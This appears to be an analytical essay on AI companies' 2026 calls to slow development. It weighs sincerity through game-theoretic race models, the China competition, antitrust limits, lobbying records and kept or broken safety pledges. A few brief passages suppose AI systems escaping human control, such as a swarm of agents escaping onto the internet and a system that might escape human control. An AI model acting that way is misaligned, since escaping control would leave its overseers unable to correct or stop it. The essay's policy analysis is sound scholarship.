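At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get AI right, but it "would require some coordination". He was thinking of competition between countries as well as companies. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's later dates for AGI and wished he had five to ten years. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.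 But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out", according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

Hassabis's condition was therefore an agreement, which any large company or government could refuse to join, while Amodei's was a decision by the US government. By September Amodei had added to his condition, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. For no company to lose any advantage, all of them would have to slow down by about the same amount.

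OpenAI's reason for wanting common rules in November was similar. According to the summary in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* (2026), without such rules a careful company would lose to competitors that ignored the risks. Musk has said he would slow down if he could, but he thought research was unlikely to slow.

Such offers to slow down are poor evidence of sincerity, since a company that never meant to do so could safely make them too. Game theory helps show what would have to change for a sincere company to act on its offer.

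### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B must each choose to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 3 by slowing down and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company would gain by breaking the promise.

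If an inspector catches a racing company with probability q, and a company that gets caught loses 2, then racing is worth 4 − 2q on average against a company that slows down and 2 − 2q against one that races. Slowing down is worth 3 and 1 in those cases, so it is the better choice whatever the other company does if the inspector catches more than half of those who race. With a penalty of 10, catching more than one in ten would be enough. The METR employees inside Anthropic could help with detection, but so far nobody imposes a penalty.

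The game changes if racing might cause an accident that harms the racer too. Suppose there is no inspector, and this risk lowers a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5 but leaves the other payoffs unchanged. If B slows down, A now prefers to slow down as well, because 3 is more than 2.5. If B races, A still prefers to race. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both companies slow down and one where both race. Neither company wants to cheat, but each needs assurance that the other will slow down.

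How much assurance A needs depends on the payoffs. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 1 + 2p to A and racing is worth 2 + 0.5p, so A should slow down if p is greater than 2/3. Even an inspector who catches only a quarter of racing companies and imposes the penalty of 2 on them would lower this threshold to 1/3. John Strand, the owner of a security company, likewise told TechRadar that a slowdown depends on each side expecting the other to hold back.

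### Which game the leaders describe

Axios called the laboratories' situation a prisoner's dilemma in July, but the leaders' own warnings often imply an assurance game, in which each laboratory prefers restraint if the others also hold back. Which game applies depends on how likely the leaders think an accident is and how bad it would be. Suppose racing alone without an accident is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, losing the race 1 and a disaster 0. If a lone racer has a probability r of causing a disaster, its expected payoff is 4(1 − r). This is less than 3 only if r is above 25 percent, the top of the range that Amodei gave in 2023 for a civilization-scale catastrophe. But these values make disaster only one point worse than losing the race. If disaster is worth −10, a risk of just over 7 percent is enough to make mutual restraint better than racing alone.

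So a chief executive who thinks racing carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and who considers extinction far worse than losing to a competitor, should want to slow down if the others do. Amodei's range also covered dangers such as war and misuse, so it is not exactly an estimate of r. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work things out fits this game. He seems to see the race with China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which China would keep racing if the United States slowed down.

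But fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to prevent a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and everyone suffers if the technology goes wrong. In the model, the prospect of coming second destroys the value of waiting, and the players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The two-company game partly explains why. If B is going to race anyway, an accident at B would harm A whether or not A races, so A gains little by holding back, however bad the accident would be.

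### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of such a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its main assumptions. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's level of safety is the probability that it avoids disaster. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0.

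Armstrong and his co-authors also include *enmity*, e, which measures how much a team dislikes losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it:

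1. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the runner-up gets s(1 − e) on average.
2. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to slightly less than s − Δ, and would then get about s − Δ.
3. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s can be no greater than Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. When the lead is smaller,

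risk of disaster = 1 − Δ/e.

With an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 20 percent when the lead is 0.4 and 80 percent when the lead is 0.1. The danger comes from how close the teams are and how much they mind losing, even though every team knows that a disaster would hurt it. Adding teams can raise the risk, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer together.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This seems to be a reason not to publish perplexity scores, since a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has an incentive to cut precautions. But the teams in the model choose only once and cannot make agreements. Companies that did make an agreement would need such information to check that everyone was keeping it.

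In the model, everyone also suffers equally from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race over many rounds, careful developers pay extra and move more slowly, but careless ones bear the risk themselves. If AI accidents worked this way, a company's fear for its own future might greatly reduce the need for regulation. This assumption is plausible for a faulty product, but not for a swarm of agents that escapes onto the internet.

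### When rivals can cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, examines how AI companies might escape a race. It identifies five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that the others will cooperate, more to gain if everyone cooperates, less to lose from cooperating alone, less to gain from cheating alone, and more to lose if nobody cooperates. The last four correspond to the numbers in the first table.

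Amodei's "Race to the Top" mainly reduces what a company loses by being careful alone. He argues that recruits, and sometimes customers and the press, reward a company for responsible behavior, so competitors copy it. If these rewards raised the payoff for slowing down alone from 1 to more than 2, a company would slow down even if its rival raced. Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause because it did not want to stop alone, so the rewards are probably not that large for anything as demanding as a long pause. They may well be large enough for less demanding measures such as admitting evaluators, which Altman and Amodei agreed to on the same day.

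Countries may also have more reason to cooperate than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that people who favor racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes that their description is accurate. One objection is that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the table, if B will slow down whatever A does, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. But if A's racing will cause B to race as well, A gets only 2 by racing, so slowing down is better.

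What leaders say can similarly raise the risk of disaster by increasing enmity. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, if a team leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, the risk is 50 percent. If leaders persuade their employees and governments that a rival's victory would be terrible, and enmity rises to 0.8, the risk rises to 75 percent, even though nobody's technology has changed.

The history of the companies gives the criticism some support. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google because they did not trust it with AGI. People who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic, and Musk also set up a competitor to OpenAI. Each new company added to the competition, but it did so by building models, and there was a lot of money to be made from AI regardless of what anyone said about a race.

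Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts more than demonstrates that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also finds a contradiction in the argument. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

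Amodei partly answers the last point, since he wants to use the American lead to slow down and make AI easier to control. The other questions are harder for him. A lead of a few months might be decisive if recursive self-improvement soon turns it into years, but it might matter very little if progress depends on factories and experiments.

### Would China overtake the United States?

Chinese executives have also said they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was his company's goal. He said Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever and that his problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective, and later that year described it as a step toward superintelligence. These statements support Amodei's claim that competitors in China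 are building the same technology. Liang's remark about chips also supports Amodei's view that limited access to them is holding those competitors back.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts Chinese companies about six to seven months behind American ones, near the low end of Amodei's estimate. On the simplest assumption, that lead is too short for the slowdown Amodei wants. If American companies worked at half speed for two years, they would make one year's progress, while Chinese companies that made two years' progress would gain twelve months and take the lead.

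ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies use American models to train their own, a method called distillation, and copy techniques that Americans have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Following the Americans therefore saves them about as much time as the gap that remains, and it would help them less if the Americans slowed down.

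The effect on the American lead also depends on the kind of slowdown. If American companies kept building models but delayed their release by six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead more, though perhaps less than expected, because each improvement requires several times as much computing power as the one before. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power loses only about 30 percent of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China in order to regulate. This is an estimate, and Chinese companies could also learn from stolen weights or published research, but it weakens the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead.

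A much longer slowdown would probably need China's agreement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is a good plan if China is playing an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If it is not, the United States can limit its losses by ending the pause.

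Anthropic relies more on export controls. Tarun Chhabra, who handles national security policy for the company, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra (2025) also said that Anthropic had stopped serving any company majority-owned from China or another restricted region, wherever that company is based. Anthropic presumably gave up revenue, but it also made its models harder for Chinese competitors to use.

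Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in computing power. The model by Armstrong and his co-authors supports part of this, because a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, but the lead helps only if the leader uses it for that purpose. President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", but he has shown no wish to use the lead to take more precautions.

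### How China responded

The Chinese government described the September calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. According to Alberto, the state-run Global Times wrote that the calls were meant to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and exclude China from global governance.

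The complaint has some basis in Amodei's proposal. He asked for an agreement with China while also asking Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that slows both countries. Such a threat might work, but it would also seem to confirm what the Global Times wrote.

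China's public hostility did not end all cooperation. Later in September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline might provide some of the trust that an agreement would need, since each government would hear about the other's accidents, but it doesn't slow AI development.

### Using China as a reason to avoid rules

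Some critics think American companies and politicians invoke China mainly to escape regulation. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) wrote in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that Trump had presented regulation as a clear way for the United States to "lose" the race, and that his allies had spread fears of Chinese control of AI infrastructure. They noted that OpenAI had proposed making any federal requirements on AI companies voluntary.

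Competition with China is a poor argument against many of the rules in question. Requiring companies to report serious incidents or give an evaluator access takes little time away from research, and would not cause Chinese companies to overtake American ones. The argument is stronger against a long, unilateral halt.

Amodei invokes China for a different purpose, because he wants more regulation as well as stricter export controls. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, suspects him for that reason. It argues that Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators becomes a competitive advantage if the government imposes the same burden on its rivals. This is possible, but the advantage over OpenAI would be small, because OpenAI had already promised to admit them.

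### What antitrust law forbids

Even if American companies trusted one another, antitrust law might bar them from agreeing on a slowdown. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, without studying their effects, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets, rig bids or restrict output. For most other agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

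A pact to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output under antitrust law. If a court saw it as a bare agreement to produce less, Holland & Knight think a safety justification would probably fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban by saying that cheap work would endanger the public. Companies would face less legal risk if they agreed to share safety research and each decided its own schedule. But that would not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each company could still choose to race.

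It is also unclear how far competitors may legally collaborate. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* (2026), in December 2024 the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) reported that some antitrust experts said existing law already allowed companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophes.

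Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI disagreed. Altman had said there was no need to wait for an exemption, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* (2026) adds that these talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing development.

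The two companies could therefore both be right. Shared testing methods and warnings about dangerous behavior probably don't need a waiver, but the limits on speed that Amodei had in mind might. OpenAI seems to have recognized the difference, because UA.News reports that it asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Altman also had a practical reason not to wait, since he told employees that the companies would have to create a standards body without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* (2026).

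Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that in October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging". The exemption Koenig describes would cover a coordinated slowdown and is broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

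The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could also be profitable. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) takes Amodei's wish for the government to mediate as a sign that he knew the talks would otherwise be legally dangerous. He probably did, but a company that wanted to obey the law would also ask publicly for permission.

Congress has considered a smaller exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defense bill. It would not let companies agree on how fast to develop AI.

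A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another. It would also create a penalty for racing, where none exists now. Amodei made a related point in September, writing that regulation was the most effective way to pace AI because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, 2026).

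## Statements compared with lobbying, spending and kept promises

A chief executive can publish an essay about slowing down without meaning it, because doing so costs the company almost nothing. An insincere executive is less likely to delay a training run, which sets the company back by weeks, or to support a binding law, which may cost it money for years. Such acts are *costly signals*, and they are better evidence of what a company wants than its statements are.

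### How a costly signal works

Suppose looking responsible is worth $50 million to a company, through easier hiring and friendlier regulators, and a six-week delay costs it $200 million. A company that cares nothing for safety would lose $150 million by delaying, so it doesn't delay. A company that values the extra safety at $170 million would get $220 million in total benefits, more than the delay costs, so it delays. Observers can therefore infer from a delay that the company cares about safety. They can't infer this from the essay, because both companies would publish it.

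The inference fails when a good reputation is valuable enough. If looking responsible is worth $250 million, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares, the indifferent company will delay too. This is partly why it matters that Anthropic promoted its November delay only after its public offering.

The idea of costly signaling came to AI policy from the study of international relations. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that war can result when governments cannot credibly signal to each other. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* uses the example of trade sanctions. A government that cares little about a dispute has reason to pretend otherwise. But sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so a government that is pretending will probably not impose them.

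In October 2023 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI. It described four kinds of costly signal, which fit the companies' conduct fairly well:

- *Tying hands* means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start, like the progress a company loses by delaying a training run.
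- *Installment costs* come later and continue, as when a company lets outside evaluators stay in its offices.
- *Reducible costs* are paid at the start, but the company may earn them back. Research on making models easier to understand might also attract customers.

A promise ties a company's hands only if the company is penalized for breaking it. Anthropic withdrew its promise and still held a record public offering, so the penalty cannot have been very large.

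A CSET paper co-written by Helen Toner cites Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its chatbot, Claude, among its examples of signals. OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT first, which suggests that even a sincere signal may not change what rivals do.

Anthropic made a similar choice on April 7, 2026. It published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, though the announcement also advertised the model's capabilities.

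Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is harder to explain as advertising. The company lost a contract over its limits on military use, and the department then designated it a "supply chain risk" and cut commercial ties, as Drew (2026) reported in *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD*. Anthropic may have gained some admirers, but few companies would choose to lose business this way to get them.

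### Altman's request for licensing

In May 2023 Altman urged the Senate to set up federal licensing and outside audits for AI. The same year, OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act, arguing that models like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a particular use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) documents both positions. Lovely adds that Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if the rules became too onerous, then quickly withdrew the threat.

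These positions are easier to reconcile than critics often allow. Altman had said he wanted rules for future models, and GPT-4 was already on sale. In November 2023 he said heavy regulation was probably not needed "even for the next couple of generations". Counting from GPT-4, that would mean stricter rules from about GPT-6.

His 2025 congressional testimony is harder to defend. He told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, but the licensing he had requested in 2023 is a form of government approval. He may have changed his mind about how dangerous the models were, or about how well the government would run such a system, but he was no longer asking for one.

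OpenAI remained wary of official control in 2026. When it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government, it said that this process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On September 9, days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The call roughly fits the timetable Altman gave in 2023. But a mandatory rule can still let the developer make the final decision on a release, as OpenAI's June plan did, so the call amounts to a return to licensing only if OpenAI accepts that an agency may refuse a release.

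### Positions on state laws

State bills are a better test of companies' positions than general appeals, because each bill contained specific duties and some became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was the most demanding. OpenAI objected to its requirements for outside evaluations and incident reports, and Meta objected to its requirement for risk assessments before release. California's SB 53 of 2025 mainly requires transparency. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The table gives the positions that the Future of Life Institute recorded up to June 2026.

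| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Federal law overriding state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, helped change the bill, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group | Wanted federal leadership and warned against state rules |
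| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through a trade group | Supported |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No public position | No public position | No public position |

Anthropic's record matches its statements best, but it was least enthusiastic about the bill that would have burdened it most. SB 53, which it endorsed, was less of a burden because Anthropic already published much of the kind of information the law requires. OpenAI took no public position on SB 53 itself, but it wrote to Newsom urging California to align its rules with federal and international ones instead of adding its own. OpenAI may have changed its mind by the time it supported the Illinois bill, but that bill also would have added fewer new obligations, because California and New York had already passed similar laws.

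Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024 was evidence that he meant it, because his own company, xAI, would have had to comply. xAI's later silence makes it harder to tell whether he would still support such a law.

Trade groups make lobbying harder to trace. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the Illinois bill. A company can benefit from that opposition without publicly opposing the bill itself, but a member may also disagree with its association on a particular bill. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence that it is neutral if it belongs to an active trade group.

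### Political money

Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz founded Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025. It aims to fight "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety testing before release and liability requirements, and backs candidates who want a single national framework. By May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million. Chris Lehane of OpenAI says the company does not directly fund any such group.

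On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. The donation fits Anthropic's public statements, but it was small for a company that investors valued at $380 billion that month. Leading the Future had raised more than six times as much.

Brockman's fund opposes laws that require testing before release, yet in a November essay he and Altman proposed requiring developers to prove their safeguards at each capability threshold. These positions are compatible if he wants companies, not government, to set the standards. The essay is therefore not good evidence that he would support binding law.

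### Studies of kept promises

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a program to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers independently scored every company and discussed the cases where they disagreed, about a quarter of the total. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

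The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 received zero and the average was 17 percent. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. That is a poor result for companies that warn about what thieves could do with their models, though some may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

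The method can also overstate compliance. The average for labeling AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with organizations in that field, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave such credit deliberately, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter reading. They could not tell which practices companies would have adopted without a promise.

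At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks for managing severe risks. The Future of Life Institute checked nine developers, seven of which had made this promise. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had not. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists. It is harder to check whether a company follows it, and the institute relied partly on the companies' own answers for this. A company also still counts as having published a framework if it later removes the most demanding part.

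The institute's wider index covers 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute gathered public evidence and survey answers up to June 3, 2026, and gave them to seven outside experts, who assigned letter grades without fixed weights. The institute then averaged the grades.

| | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | Published a framework as promised in Seoul (June 2026) | Safety index, out of 4.3 (June 2026) |
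|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Yes | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Yes | 2.28 (C) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | Yes | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Meta | 66.7% | Yes | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | 0.65 (F) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | 0.33 (F) |

No company scored above a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a lasting replacement. The institute also judged that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

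OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It also said that external testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Amodei's proposed law would change the second practice by requiring assessments before internal use.

The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement demanding that prohibition and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which did not answer, told AFP that the framework did not suit a developer of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Small differences in score also mean little. OpenAI's score is so close to a C+ that the institute calls it a C+ in part of the text.

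A bigger problem for judging sincerity is that the index measures how safe a company's practices look, not whether it kept its promises. A company that makes no promises and does nothing about safety gets an F without having broken its word, and Anthropic can withdraw its most important promise and still rank first. The evidence also predates the autumn's calls to slow down, so the grades can't be used to judge whether anyone acted on those calls.

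None of these studies covers informal assurances well. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay critical of Anthropic, claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capability. Anthropic later released models that it described as the most advanced available. If the claim is right, some people joined or funded the company because of an unpublished promise, and outsiders have little chance of establishing exactly what its leaders told them.

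Limits on military use are almost as hard to check. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military work. Anthropic kept some limits even though doing so hurt the company considerably. But when an interviewer asked Amodei, its chief executive, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used its system. He maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's limits, because a person made the final decision. Outsiders can hardly judge whether those limits held if the chief executive does not know how the military used the system.

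### Spending on computing

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. This was 77 percent more than the year before. In July Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. That summer Hassabis was arguing that developers were not giving themselves enough time. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #162*.

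Spending this much does not rule out wanting to slow down. The companies made most of these plans before September, and data centers take years to build. Amazon and Meta had not asked for a slowdown. Those who did ask mostly wanted everyone to slow down together, and a company that expects its rivals to refuse has reason to keep buying chips.

Total spending also does not show how fast a company is developing new models, because the same chips can train models, serve customers or run safety tests. Suppose a company doubles its computing power from 100 units to 200, but cuts the share it uses for training from 60 percent to 25. Its training falls from 60 units to 50. If it keeps the share at 60 percent, its training doubles to 120. The capital budget shows the same increase in both cases. Zuckerberg has said Meta uses a "significant majority" of its computing power to serve people, but that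 is too vague to show whether its training is growing or shrinking.

A company's spending would contradict its leader's call to slow down if the company used more computing power to train its next models during a slowdown it had announced, or exceeded a limit it had accepted. Ordering new clusters mainly for automated AI research after asking others to limit such research would also be inconsistent. An embedded evaluator with access to internal records could detect either, but someone reading the company's accounts usually could not.

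Heavy spending also makes later restraint more expensive. If a $10 billion cluster loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle for six weeks wastes about $230 million. The company can avoid much of that loss if it has enough customers to keep the chips busy. A company that has borrowed against the expected profits from its next model has fewer choices. Its leaders may sincerely promise to stop and later find that they cannot afford to.

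### The main statements and what became of them

The table covers statements up to early December 2026. "Never applied" means the condition for acting has not arisen, and "unknown" means no public evidence is good enough to decide.

| Company | Statement | Cost to the speaker so far | Could an outsider check it? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stop competing with, and help, a careful rival close to AGI (2018) | None | Hardly, since OpenAI judges whether a rival qualifies | Never applied |
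| OpenAI | Request for federal licensing (2023) | Little | Yes, from testimony and lobbying | No, Altman opposed government approval in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Admit embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Unknown | Yes, once they arrive | Not by the end of October; unknown since |
| OpenAI | Pause some work on its most capable models (September 2026) | Delayed work; amount unknown | Only with inside access | Unknown |
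| OpenAI | Never build superintelligence if people would lose control (November 2026) | None | No, there is no agreed test | Never applied |
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Extra work on safeguards | Partly | Withdrawn in February 2026 before it applied |
| Anthropic | No domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | A contract and commercial ties with the Defense Department | Hardly, because military use is secret | It refused to drop the limits; actual use unknown |
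| Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Risk of bad publicity before its share sale | Yes | Yes, from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Delay pretraining by at least six weeks (November 2026) | Lost progress; amount unknown | Perhaps by METR's staff | Unknown until January 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis's support for a coordinated slowdown (2026) | None | No, he named no trigger | Never applied |
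| Meta | Release its general intelligence openly (2024) | Possible sales of the models it gave away | Yes | Partly, it now releases only some models |
| Microsoft | Stop developing a system that might escape human control (2025) | None known | No, Suleyman named no test | Unknown |
| xAI | Musk's support for SB 1047 (2024) | None, because of the veto | Yes | He supported the bill, but it never became law |
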